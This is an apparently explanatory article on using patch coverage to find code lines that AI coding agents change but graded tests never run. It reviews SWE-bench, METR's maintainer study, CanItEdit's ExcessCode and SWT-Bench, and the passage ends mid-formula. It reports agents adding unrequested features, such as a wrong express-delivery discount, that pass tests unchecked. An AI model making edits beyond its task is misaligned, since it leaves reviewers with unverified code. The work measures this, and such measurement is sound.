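# Patch coverage of agent-modified lines as a measure of unverified code changes

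## How coding agents are graded and what a coverage tool records

Software teams have long used patch coverage to check how well tests exercise a proposed change. A patch is the set of lines that a change adds to a body of code and deletes from it. Its patch coverage is the share of the changed lines that at least one test runs, leaving out comments and other lines that cannot run. The measure is now relevant to AI because coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, also write patches. Evaluators usually give an agent a programming task, run a set of tests on the resulting code, and count the task as done if the tests pass. The tests can pass without running some of the lines the agent changed.

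### What a task contains

*SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), introduced a widely used format for such tasks. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review and may merge. The benchmark keeps only merged pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or a feature request) and edited the project's test files. For each one, a script puts changes to files with a word like "test" in their path into the test patch, and the rest into the developer patch, which benchmark papers also call the gold patch. After further filtering, 2,294 tasks remained.

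The agent gets the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the pull request, plus the text of the issue. It does not get the developer patch or the tests that came with it.

Jimenez and colleagues sorted those tests into two groups by running the test files from each pull request twice, once without the developer's patch and once with it. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the issue is fixed. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks for regressions, meaning damage to things that already worked. They excluded pull requests that had no fail-to-pass test.

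Grading repeats the procedure with the agent's patch in place of the developer's. The harness, the program that runs the benchmark, restores the original repository, adds the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the same test files. The task counts as resolved only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. The share of tasks resolved is called the pass rate, or resolve rate.

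The first group can be small. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests, includes an example from sympy, an algebra library. The issue reports that a function called `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test gains one assertion, that `kernS` returns the right expression for that text. An agent could fix the crash in two lines or two hundred, and the new assertion would still test only that one input.

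That is close to the median SWE-bench task, which has one fail-to-pass test, 51 pass-to-pass tests, and a developer patch that changes about 15 lines. The harness also skips most of the project's test suite. It runs only the files that the test patch touches, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They add that a model's patch may pass and still introduce bugs that the tests do not cover.

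Tests can also reject correct patches, which makes scores too low, and for a while that was the more prominent complaint. The best model in the original paper resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. By February 2026 the top score on the easier Verified subset was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The company gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Every frontier model it probed could recall the developer patch or the wording of some tasks. And of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, 59.4% had material faults in their tests or descriptions, mostly tests that required details the issue never mentioned.

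OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. That audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, includes a category for tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a pipeline of AI agents with a human making the final decision put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI calls the category "low-coverage tests", where coverage means how much of the requested feature the tests check. Finding out whether the tests run the lines of a given patch requires a different tool.

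### What a coverage tool records

Coverage.py is one such tool for Python, and it works in three phases. While the tests run, it receives events from the Python interpreter and records the file and line number of each line that executes. It then works out which lines are executable by reading the table of line numbers in the compiled Python files and analyzing the source to exclude docstrings and similar lines. Finally, it compares the two sets and reports the executable lines that never ran.

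Line coverage is the number of executable lines that ran divided by the total number of executable lines. In an example from the Coverage.py FAQ, the tests missed 901 of a program's 1,514 statements, so coverage was (1514 − 901) / 1514, or 40.49%.

An invented example is easier to see through. Suppose a function prices parcels at 4 dollars plus 3 dollars a kilo, and an issue says the rate should be 2 dollars a kilo. The developer patch changes one number. The fail-to-pass test asserts that `ship_cost(3)` equals 10, where the old code gave 13. An agent makes the same correction, and also adds an express option that nobody asked for:

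```python
1  def ship_cost(weight, express=False):
2      """Price of a parcel in dollars."""
3      cost = 4 + 2 * weight
4      if express:
5          cost = cost - 10
6      return cost
```

Line 1 runs when Python loads the file. Lines 3, 4 and 6 run when the test calls the function. Line 2 is documentation and does not count. Line 5 never runs, because the test leaves `express` at its default of `False`. So four of the five executable lines ran, and line coverage is 80%. (Over the four lines the agent changed, it is three out of four, and that second fraction is the patch coverage.)

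Line 5 is also wrong. It subtracts 10 dollars for express delivery when it should add 10 dollars. The test still passes, and the task counts as resolved.

The test could not have done otherwise. Put `cost + 10` on line 5, or `cost - 1000`, or a command that halts the program, and the test still executes the same steps in the same order and ends in the same result. A pass is therefore equally probable whether line 5 is right or wrong, and by Bayes' rule, observing one leaves the odds where they were:

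$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times 1$$

A resolved task can contain changed lines that the tests never ran. These lines may be correct, but there is no evidence either way.

The last ratio is very close to 1, but not exactly 1. Python parses a whole file before running it, so a syntax error on line 5 would have stopped the test from starting. A line that never runs can also break one that does. An assignment anywhere in a function makes the name local to that function, and using the name before any assignment has run is an error. This kind of error caused the sympy crash above. An agent that got line 3 right may also be slightly more likely to have got line 5 right, though that is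 a guess from reputation, and nobody would accept it in place of a test.

A line that the tests run may still go unchecked, because a test can call a function and assert nothing that depends on what the function did. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, gives an example. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for `handle_mail_rule`, a function in the document manager paperless-ngx. The test had three assertions, including one that the result equals 0. When the benchmark replaced the function's entire body with `return 0`, all three assertions still held. A coverage tool would have marked lines of the real function as run, even though the test passes with or without them. Coverage can therefore show that these tests did not check a line, but not that they did.

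### Why unrequested edits tend to go untested

The graded tests don't cover the express option because it was outside the task and the tests existed before the agent began work. The fail-to-pass tests came with the developer's patch and exercise what the developer changed. The pass-to-pass tests exercise behaviour the project already had. Any option, fallback or error handler that the agent adds on its own is neither part of the developer's change nor existing behaviour, so the tests will run it only by chance.

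Agents often write their own tests. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 81.5% of agent patches edit a test file, but those edits do not count towards the grade.

Still, tests can run code that nobody asked for. In the parcel function, line 4 belongs to the unrequested option but runs on every call. The test even checks it to some extent, since it would have failed with an answer of 0 if the agent had written `if not express`. But the test still passes if lines 4 and 5 are both removed, so the task did not need them. The test also ran and checked line 3, which the task did need. A coverage tool records only whether a line ran, not whether anything checked its behaviour or whether the task needed it.

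The lines that tests leave uncovered can differ greatly from the lines the issue didn't request. If an agent tidies up an old function unrelated to the issue, the pass-to-pass tests may run every line of the rewrite, so coverage will be high on an edit that a reviewer might well send back. Conversely, a fix that the issue requires may include a branch for a rare case that the developer's tests skip. Uncovered and unrequested lines tend to coincide, most strongly in new code that adds behaviour.

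### How often maintainers would refuse a passing patch

A study published in March 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives direct evidence that a pass leaves a good deal unmeasured. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and decided whether to merge each one or ask for changes. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody told the reviewers which patches came from a human. For the main comparison, METR sent out only patches that had passed the automated grader and assumed that maintainers would reject the others. That assumption looks safe enough, because in a side check on 27 issues, the grader had failed a valid patch in only one.

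Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged, as a baseline. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 50%.

On that adjusted scale, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. METR also found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than pass rates, but the result weakened when METR dropped one model, and METR treats it as only suggestive.

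The study did not measure coverage, so it is unknown how many of the rejected patches contained lines that no graded test ran. Reviewers saw no test or coverage output, and METR told them to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests. The reasons for rejection suggest that unrun lines could explain only part of the gap. Some patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Maintainers rejected others for code quality, such as verbose code or a disregard for the project's conventions, and a patch can have these problems even when tests run every line. The models are also now about a year old or more, and each had a single attempt without the reviewer feedback that a human contributor would normally get. METR explicitly says it is not claiming a limit on what agents can do.

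Some newer benchmarks grade more than test results. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings and adds a separate scope check that limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. These limits can catch a sprawling patch, but they don't distinguish lines the tests ran from lines they never reached. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) gives partial credit on weighted criteria and adds pass/fail gates for problems that would make a maintainer refuse to merge. Its median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 in SWE-bench, which leaves much more room for lines that no test reaches.

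## Patch coverage in continuous integration

Software teams had to deal with unverified changes in each other's patches long before agents wrote any. Many teams use continuous integration, in which a server builds the project and runs its tests each time someone proposes a change. Services such as Codecov and Datadog compare the coverage data from those tests with the changed lines and post the patch coverage percentage on the pull request.

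Marinescu, Hosek and Cadar (2014), in *COVRIG*, a study of six open-source C and C++ programs, define that percentage in a way that comes to this:

$$\text{patch coverage} = \frac{\text{executable changed lines that at least one test runs}}{\text{all executable changed lines}}$$

Patch coverage is the share of lines added or modified by a patch that tests run, measured on the code as it stands after the patch. The uncovered share is one minus this figure. Deleted lines are not counted, because no test can run them. *Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) excludes them for the same reason. A patch that only deletes a safety check therefore has no patch coverage figure. According to Codecov's *Coverage Percentages*, the service shows "ø" instead of a number when a patch touches no line that the coverage tool tracks. This seems right, since a 0% or a 100% would distort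 any average over many patches.

Project coverage is the same fraction taken over the whole codebase, and it can fall when patch coverage is high or rise when patch coverage is low. Codecov's *Unexpected drop in project coverage for Pull Request* gives the example of a file with 60 lines of code, of which the tests run 20. If a developer removes 10 of the tested lines, coverage drops from 33% to 20% (10 lines out of 50), although the remaining lines are as well tested as before. Extending the example, if the developer also adds 4 new lines and tests them all, patch coverage is 100%, but coverage of the file still falls from 33% to 26% (14 lines out of 54). If the developer instead deletes 20 untested lines from the original file and adds 4 untested ones, coverage of the file rises to 45% while patch coverage is zero.

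### Why teams gate on the patch

A merge gate blocks a pull request until it meets some condition, such as a minimum coverage. Gating on project coverage works badly in a large project because new code has little effect on the total. Hilton, Bell and Marinov point out in *A Large-Scale Study of Test Coverage Evolution* (2018) that in a project of a million lines, a change in the coverage of 100 lines moves the total by 0.01 percentage points.

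Random variation can easily be larger than that. Tests that depend on timing or random numbers don't run the same lines every time, and in the database Redis, Marinescu and colleagues found an average of 31 lines per version that ran in some test runs but not in others. Projects loosen the gate to allow for this variation. *Code, Test, and Coverage Evolution in Mature Software Systems* (Bailey and Cadar, 2025) reports that the text editor Vim tolerates drops in project coverage of less than 0.05%. The download tool curl stopped using its coverage service in 2018 after large swings. Vim has about 108,000 executable lines, so its tolerance would allow a patch of 54 lines that no test runs. Its patch coverage would be 0%, so any patch coverage threshold would catch it.

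Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, consider 99% coverage of a single commit a reasonable goal and 90% a good lower limit. For a whole project, they call 60% acceptable and 90% exemplary, and think aiming higher is mostly not worthwhile. Hu (2024), in *Why Patch Coverage is More Important Than Project Coverage*, argues for 100% patch coverage, though the post appeared on the blog of Codecov, which sells coverage measurement. Google doesn't set a company-wide threshold. Its teams can opt into a set of levels, which in 2019 required between 70% and 90% coverage of each change.

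The choice between patch coverage thresholds of 90%, 99% and 100% hardly matters for small patches. In the six programs that Marinescu and colleagues studied, the median patch had between 4 and 7 executable lines. Missing one line out of 7 lowers a patch's coverage to 86%, so all three thresholds require the tests to run every line of a typical patch in those programs.

Developers also ignore these checks. For the master's thesis *Exploring Code Coverage in Open-Source Development*, Sterk (2023) surveyed 278 developers about why. Codecov provided data and a supervisor for the thesis. Some respondents said that the code was hard to test or the change was trivial, and some said that the pull request was too important to wait. Arguelles and colleagues worry more that teams under pressure to reach a coverage target may write worthless tests. A test that runs the new lines but asserts nothing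 would satisfy every check described here.

### Details that change the number

Two tools can give the same patch different scores, partly because a line can run without all of its code running. Datadog's *Code Coverage Calculation* gives the example of a line that sets a name to `user.name` if there is a user and to `"anonymous"` if there isn't. If the tests always supply a user, they never run the `"anonymous"` case. Datadog calls such a line partially covered and does not count it as covered in either the project or the patch figure. This requires a coverage report that includes data on branches, the alternative paths out of a condition. Without that data, the line counts as covered.

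The effect can be large on a small patch. In the parcel function, the tests ran three of the four lines the agent changed, so patch coverage was 75%. One of those three lines was `if express:`, and the tests only took the path where `express` is false. With branch data, patch coverage under Datadog's rule would be 50% for the same code and tests.

Renaming variables can also produce odd scores. In *Why is patch 0.00% with a red X?*, an undated thread on Codecov's forum, toymachiner62 asked why a pull request that only renamed some variables had failed the patch check. The answer was that Codecov treated each modified line as one line removed and one added. No test ran these lines before or after the change, so the patch scored 0%. (Codecov may have changed this since.) The score is harsh on a developer who made nothing worse, but it correctly marks the renamed lines as untested. In Python,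 a misspelt variable on such a line will go unnoticed until a user's input reaches it.

Patch coverage also depends on which tests have run. Datadog merges all the reports it receives for a commit and counts a line as covered if any report marks it as covered, so a patch's coverage can be low after the unit tests and rise once the integration tests finish. A patch coverage figure therefore needs a note of which tests ran, how the tool treats partly executed lines, and what it counts as a changed line.

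### Sorting code by age and coverage

A single percentage also doesn't show what a patch did to the rest of the code. In *Differential coverage*, Cox (2020) proposes a finer classification, which he built into an open-source tool at the chip company Mediatek. The tool takes the coverage of the old version (the baseline), the coverage of the current version, and the list of text changes between them. It then determines, for each version, whether each line was code and whether the tests ran it. Like Codecov, it treats a changed line as a deletion and an insertion at the same place, so changed code counts as new.

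This gives twelve categories, eight of which describe code that exists in the current version. The numbers in the table are Cox's order of priority for review.

| Code in the current version | Tests do not run it now | Tests run it now |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written | Uncovered new code (1) | Gained coverage, new code (7) |
| Old text that has only now become code | Uncovered included code (3) | Gained coverage, included code (6) |
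| Old code that tests used to run | Lost baseline coverage (2) | Covered baseline code (8) |
| Old code that tests did not run | Uncovered baseline code (4) | Gained baseline coverage (5) |

The other four categories cover code that someone has deleted or excluded from compilation, and they rank last. "Old text that has only now become code" applies mostly to languages like C++, where a compiler setting can switch a block on or off.

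Cox gives two reasons for ranking new unexercised code first. Its author still remembers what it should do and how to exercise it. Old unexercised code has also been with users for a while without causing trouble, so Cox expects that to continue. The second reason applies equally to an agent's patch. The first is weaker there because a reviewer may have no author to ask once the agent's session has ended, but that makes the new lines more of a concern.

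Patch coverage does not detect lost baseline coverage, where tests stop running unchanged lines that they ran before the patch. For example, if a patch adds an early return to a function, the tests may run every new line, for a patch coverage of 100%, but no longer run the older lines below the return. Finding these lines takes two coverage runs, one before the patch and one after.

Cox's gate requires the total of uncovered new code, uncovered included code and lost baseline coverage to be zero. He uses two versions of a small program to show why comparing percentages is a weaker check. The tests run 11 of 17 lines in both, so coverage stays at 64.7%, even though the changes between the versions are largely untested. The rule is strict enough to need exceptions, so Cox lets teams exclude code that should be unreachable and lets a manager sign off a release that fails. However, if a team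 merges untested lines and then takes the result as its new baseline, those lines become *old* uncovered code and fall to fourth place, and the gate no longer counts them.

Cox also calls coverage an "entirely negative metric". He argues that 100% coverage, unlike a lower figure, has no clear meaning because tests can run code without checking it, as the `handle_mail_rule` test did. He goes a bit far in adding that anything below 100% means the project needs more tests. His own exclusions for unreachable code are a counterexample, and Arguelles and colleagues note that debug logging is often not worth testing, so the need for a test has to be judged for each uncovered line.

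### Do untested changes have more faults?

People merge many untested changes. In the six programs that Marinescu and colleagues studied, patch coverage, the share of changed lines that tests ran, ranged from 21% in Binutils to 85% in Git. Redis had project coverage of about 60% but patch coverage of 30%. Tests added within the next ten revisions covered at most another 6.4% of the changed lines. Bailey and Cadar did a similar study of 13,610 revisions across nine C and C++ projects and found that most patches were either well covered or hardly covered at all. There should therefore be enough untested changes to show whether they are especially dangerous.

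*Did We Test Our Changes?* (Eder, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2013) is the study that addresses this most directly. It followed a business system at the insurer Munich Re for 14 months and two releases. The system had about 22,000 methods (named blocks of code, like functions) in 340,000 lines of C#. For each release, testers ran a suite of 65 system tests three times, many of the tests by hand, while a profiler recorded which methods ran. Change coverage, the share of changed methods that were tested after the change, was 44% for one release and 45% for the other.

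They then looked at which methods developers had to fix after release. The company allowed only severe bugs to be fixed directly in the live system, so each of the 33 fixes marked a serious fault.

| Methods | Fixes, release 1 | Share of methods fixed | Fixes, release 2 | Share of methods fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, not tested | 10 | 0.53% | 4 | 0.21% |
| Changed, tested | 5 | 0.34% | 3 | 0.19% |

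Eder and colleagues conclude that field bugs are substantially more likely in methods that were changed and not tested. That is true compared with the system as a whole, but patch coverage distinguishes changed methods that tests ran from changed methods that they didn't, and the evidence for a difference between those two groups is thin. Changed methods account for 22 of the fixes, and 14 of those 22 were in untested methods. About 55% of changed methods were untested, so one would expect around 12 if testing had made no difference at all.

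The figures are much stronger evidence that change matters. Among untested methods, the changed ones needed fixes nearly four times as often as the unchanged ones. This supports Cox's decision to put new unexercised code ahead of old, and also supports gating on the patch instead of the project. It doesn't establish that running a changed method in a test makes it safer. Eder and colleagues say they found too few bugs to generalise.

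Marinescu and colleagues collected 85 bug fixes from three projects, treated the lines that each fix removed or modified as the buggy code, and checked whether tests had run those lines before the fix. If bugs are more common in untested code, the buggy lines should have had lower coverage than patches in general.

| Project | Bug fixes | Coverage of the buggy lines | Coverage of all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
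| Memcached | 41 | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Redis | 22 | 65.2% | 30.4% |
| ØMQ | 22 | 35.8% | 56.9% |

Only ØMQ fits the expectation, and Redis strongly contradicts it. Marinescu and colleagues do not infer a correlation in either direction, because the sample is small and depends on which bugs people reported. Heavily used code probably has more tests and more of its bugs reported, which could explain the Redis result. Bailey and Cadar left the question out of their larger study because they lacked bug data.

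*Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović et al., 2024) describes a three-month experiment at Google in 2019 that hid coverage information for 29,149 randomly chosen code changes, with 28,557 others as a control. Hiding it had no significant effect on how much coverage improved during review, but the median change already had over 90% coverage when review began, which left little room for improvement. In the great majority of changes, nobody tried to open the detailed coverage logs, and for these, hiding coverage raised reviewers' median active time from 584 seconds to 658. The experiment did not track defects.

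The same paper introduces a tool that comments on uncovered lines if they resemble code that is well tested elsewhere at Google or runs often in production. It concludes that the tool prevents defects, based on an inspection of 200 cases in which the flagged code had disappeared by the end of review. In some of them, the programmer had fixed a bug. However, the tool had kept its comment hidden in half of the cases, and the inspection found no difference between the two halves. The paper also describes an exchange that is more persuasive, though only an anecdote. A reviewer asked for a test of what happens when a certain call fails, and the programmer wrote the test and found a bug.

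Research on whole-project coverage is also unsettled. The 2024 paper cites a study at Ericsson that found very little correlation between coverage and defects, and one at Microsoft and Avaya that found fewer errors after release when coverage went up. Arguelles and colleagues call it an "open research question" whether coverage alone reduces defects.

Little of this numerical evidence carries over to coding agents. Human developers choose what to leave untested, and Sterk's respondents sometimes skip tests for trivial changes. That would make their untested lines safer than average and could hide a real benefit of testing. In a SWE-bench-style task, the agent doesn't choose the graded tests, which someone else wrote for a different patch, so there is less reason to expect the lines those tests miss to be harmless. However, the agent may have run those lines while working. The fault rate in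 agents' uncovered lines could be higher or lower than Munich Re's, and finding out requires testing those lines.

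## CanItEdit: counting untested changed lines as excess code

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Shinn and colleagues, 2023) introduced CanItEdit, a benchmark for language models that edit code on instruction, and a metric called ExcessCode, an early use of uncovered changed lines to judge AI edits. Continuous integration treats an uncovered changed line as a gap in the tests, but the paper treated it as a flaw in the patch. If the tests pass without running a line, the model probably didn't need to write it. The strongest model tested was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date.

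The final version of CanItEdit has 105 Python tasks, up from 54 in the first. Experienced programmers wrote them by hand to avoid code that models had already seen in training. Each task has a program to edit, a reference solution, a hidden test suite and two instructions, one descriptive and one terse ("lazy" in the paper). In the easiest task, a function returns a greeting that includes a name. The terse instruction is to put the name in uppercase, while the descriptive one specifies the expected text and gives two examples. A third of the tasks are fixes, a third add a feature, and a third make an improvement such as a cleaner structure. The model gets one program and writes out the edited version in full, whereas a coding agent would explore a repository.

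The test suites had to pass on the reference solution and fail on the original program, much like SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests. They also had to run every line of the reference solution, which Cassano and colleagues checked with Coverage.py. The case for ExcessCode depends on this coverage requirement, which SWE-bench does not have.

### What the formula divides by what

In the text of the paper, ExcessCode is the fraction of changed lines that the tests do not cover, which is the uncovered share. The next sentence describes it as an average of "mean line coverage", which would go up as edits got better, so that is presumably a slip. The code listing in the appendix computes something else again:

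$$\text{score of one edit} = \frac{\text{lines in the edited program that no test ran}}{\text{entries in the full comparison of the old and new programs}}$$

The numerator is Coverage.py's count of missed lines for the whole file, whether or not the model changed them. This wouldn't work on a real repository, because all the old untested code would count against even a one-line patch. It does little harm in CanItEdit because the tests run every line of the reference solution. If the tests miss an old line in a model's version, usually either the reference solution deleted that line or the model's edit stopped the program from reaching it (Cox's lost baseline coverage).

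The denominator is a bigger problem. The listing uses a Python comparison tool that outputs every line of both versions, including unchanged ones, plus some lines marking where similar lines differ. The same untested addition therefore scores lower in a long program than in a short one.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make a method called `flatten` read a grid row by row. EditCoder-1.3b, a small model that Cassano and colleagues trained, correctly changed three lines, then added a six-line method called `unflatten` that nobody requested. The paper gives this edit a score of 66.67. The first line of `unflatten` runs when Python loads the program, and the other five never run.

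| Way of counting | Missed lines | Divided by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered share of the changed lines | 5 | 9 | 55.6% |
| The same, with the whole of `unflatten` counted as missed | 6 | 9 | 66.7% |
| The listing in the appendix | 5 | at least 28 | at most 17.9% |

The second row matches the published figure, though that could be a coincidence. The listing can't produce that figure, because the new program has 28 lines and all of them appear in the comparison. The listing also can't run as printed, because it tries to take the length of a Python generator, which has none. The published scores must therefore have come from a different version of the code.

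The example's score of 66.67 must be a percentage, and so must the scores above 1 in the paper's results, because a program can't have more missed lines than it has lines. A published score of 0.15 therefore means 0.15%, not 15%.

To score a model, Cassano and colleagues took 20 attempts at each problem and kept those that passed the tests. They averaged the scores of the passing attempts within each problem, then averaged across problems:

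$$\text{ExcessCode} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(\frac{1}{|C_p|}\sum_{c \in C_p} \text{score}(c)\right)$$

Here $P$ is the set of problems that the model solved at least once, and $C_p$ is the set of its passing attempts at problem $p$. Leaving out failed attempts makes sense because a program that crashes early leaves many lines unrun even if they are needed. But it also means each model's average covers a different set of problems. A weak model gets a score only on the problems it solved, which are probably the easier ones. A problem it solved once in 20 attempts also counts as much as one it solved every time.

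### What the scores can support

GPT-4 scored 0.15 ± 0.09 on descriptive instructions, and DeepSeekCoder-Base 1.3b, a small open model, scored 2.79 ± 2.29 on terse ones. The number after each ± is the standard error, a measure of how much the average might shift with a different sample of problems.

Both scores are low. A single missed line in a 50-line comparison gives a score of 2%, so the great majority of GPT-4's passing edits probably had no missed lines.

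The difference between DeepSeekCoder's score and GPT-4's is not statistically significant, even though DeepSeekCoder's is almost 19 times as large. The gap is 2.64, with a standard error of about 2.29 if the two scores are treated as independent. That makes the gap 1.15 standard errors, below the usual minimum of two. The instructions also differed, which could account for part of any real gap.

An error that large relative to the average also means that very few problems are responsible for the score. Let $p_i$ be the share of a model's total that comes from problem $i$, out of $n$ problems, and let $r$ be the standard error divided by the average. The usual formula for the standard error then gives

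$$\sum_i p_i^2 = r^2 + \frac{1 - r^2}{n}$$

The largest share is at least as large as this sum, so it is at least $r^2$ when $r$ is no more than 1. For DeepSeekCoder-Base 1.3b, $r^2$ is 0.67, so a single problem contributed at least two thirds of the model's score. When the error equals the average, one problem contributed the whole score. StarCoder2 15b scored 0.04 ± 0.04 on terse instructions, so allowing for rounding, one problem contributed most of that score and perhaps all of it.

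Cassano and colleagues conclude that larger models write less excess code, and name the StarCoderBase family as one of the clearest cases. Their figures for that family bear this out for pass rates but not for ExcessCode:

| StarCoderBase, parameters | Pass rate, descriptive | ExcessCode, descriptive | Pass rate, terse | ExcessCode, terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 35.33% | 1.55 ± 0.89 | 27.05% | 0.85 ± 0.55 |
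| 7 billion | 32.90% | 0.43 ± 0.17 | 21.95% | 0.49 ± 0.37 |
| 3 billion | 14.81% | 1.22 ± 0.52 | 9.90% | 1.17 ± 0.76 |
| 1 billion | 4.90% | 0.99 ± 0.85 | 5.48% | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The largest model has the worst score on descriptive instructions. The smallest has a perfect score on terse ones, but this means little because it passed only about one attempt in 18. The errors are also too large to confirm an improvement from 0.43 ± 0.20 to 0.26 ± 0.14 that the paper attributes to a change in training method.

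The pattern across task types is more believable. Cassano and colleagues broke down five models' scores by task type, and all five models had more excess code when adding features than when fixing faults. GPT-4 scored 0.31 ± 0.19 on features and 0.05 ± 0.03 on fixes. This is consistent with untested lines coming mostly from new code that adds behaviour. However, only one of the five gaps exceeds two standard errors. All five models also worked on the same problems, so one or two unusual problems could have raised several of the scores together. Comparing each pair of models only on the problems both had solved would be a sounder way to rank them.

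### When an uncovered line is an unnecessary one

An uncovered line is almost never needed to pass the tests, but it may still be needed for the task if the tests don't check all of the task's requirements.

CanItEdit's coverage requirement largely closes that gap. If the tests run every line of the reference solution, then none of its lines run only in situations the tests never create. So when a model adds such a line, the programmer who wrote the reference solution solved the task without one. The inference works well for `unflatten`, because the tests would have had to call that method if the reference solution had included it.

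The requirement also seems to hold in practice. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) ran all 105 test suites on the reference solutions and found median coverage of 100% and mean coverage of 99.8%.

Even full line coverage doesn't make the inference certain, because one line can handle several situations. Suppose, to invent a case, that a task asks for a function that averages a list and returns 0 if the list is empty. The reference solution does it in one line:

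```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 1)
```

A model writes the same thing with a defensive branch:

```python
def average(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

If no test uses an empty list, the tests still run every line of the reference solution. In the model's version, `return 0` never runs and counts as excess, although the task requires it and the function would crash on an empty list without that branch. Branch coverage wouldn't help, because the reference solution has no branch, so the test suite needs a test with an empty list.

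One CanItEdit task is to write a tic-tac-toe strategy that beats an opponent that always takes the first free corner. The reference solution plays the three squares of the middle column and wins on its third move. Its last line raises an error if the method is called for a fourth move. No game against that opponent gets that far, so a test can reach the line only by calling the method directly a fourth time. Many programmers would consider this safeguard good practice, and one of the benchmark's own programmers wrote it. If a model ended its strategy with a similar line, that line could be counted as excess code.

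The inference is much weaker when nobody has checked the tests against a reference solution. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur also audited EDIT-Bench, a benchmark of 108 editing requests from developers' own work. It has no reference solutions, so they measured coverage on model-written solutions that passed all the tests, which they could do for 91 problems. On average, the tests ran only 64.9% of the changed lines (the median was 85.7%), and in 11 problems they ran none. ExcessCode would count every changed line in those 11 solutions as excess, including the lines that did what the developer had asked for.

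Coverage was below 75% in 39 problems, but Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, who used a language model to help classify them, judged only 4 of the test suites to be inadequate. In 14 problems the tests checked only the final outcome, and in 5 they replaced much of the program with stand-ins. In the other 16, the tests inspected the source code instead of running it. A test that searches a program's text can check a line without executing it, so an unrun line in these problems may still have been checked. Such checks are crude, however. One EDIT-Bench test looks for the exact text `traceback.format_exc()` and rejected a solution that logged the error correctly in another way.

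Ordinary projects, like those SWE-bench takes its tasks from, don't offer CanItEdit's guarantee either. In Redis, tests ran about 30% of the lines that developers changed, but that doesn't mean the other 70% were unnecessary.

An edit with a low ExcessCode score can still contain unnecessary changes, since tests can run unrequested lines too. Finding those lines requires a different method, such as Delta Residue Attribution, which removes pieces of a patch and reruns the tests to see which pieces the tests depend on.

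Evaluators can still use the reasoning behind ExcessCode on a SWE-bench-style task if they first run the graded tests on the developer patch and measure its coverage. If the tests run every line of that patch, the uncovered lines in an agent's patch are good candidates for over-editing. If the tests miss half of its lines, even an exact copy of the developer patch would be 50% uncovered.

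## SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench: how well tests cover the developer's own patch

SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench already measure how much of the developer's patch a set of tests runs, though for another purpose. Both adapt SWE-bench. The model gets the issue and the original code, but it has to write fail-to-pass tests that reproduce the problem instead of fixing it.

Such tests can help separate agents' correct patches from incorrect ones. In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) had an agent write both fixes and tests, and kept only the fixes that its tests supported. This more than doubled the share of correct fixes among those kept, to 47.8%, but retained only 20% of all the correct fixes. A test can also go from failing to passing while running only part of the patch, so both benchmarks measure coverage too. They use different formulas, and the choice matters a great deal when counting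 unverified lines.

### How SWT-Bench counts a covered line

SWT-Bench has 1,983 tasks from the same 12 Python projects as SWE-bench. Mündler and colleagues ran their experiments on a subset of 276 tasks, SWT-Bench Lite. Their measure, change coverage, includes deleted lines, which patch coverage leaves out. SWT-Bench has both versions of the code, so it measures coverage of deleted lines on the original code and of added lines on the patched code. A modified line counts once as a deletion and once as an addition, and even a patch that only deletes lines can have a change coverage figure.

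The harness counts how many times each changed line runs, first with the project's existing tests alone and then with the generated tests added. A line counts as covered only if the generated tests raise that count. Without this rule, a generated test would get credit for lines that the existing tests already run. On average, the existing tests ran 70% of the lines in the code the developer was about to patch.

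Patches also contain lines that can't run, such as documentation and configuration. To exclude them, Mündler and colleagues treat a changed line as executable only if the existing tests or the developer's new tests run it at least once. Writing $n_E(l)$, $n_D(l)$ and $n_{E+G}(l)$ for the number of times line $l$ runs under the existing tests, the developer's tests, and the existing and generated tests together, the measure is

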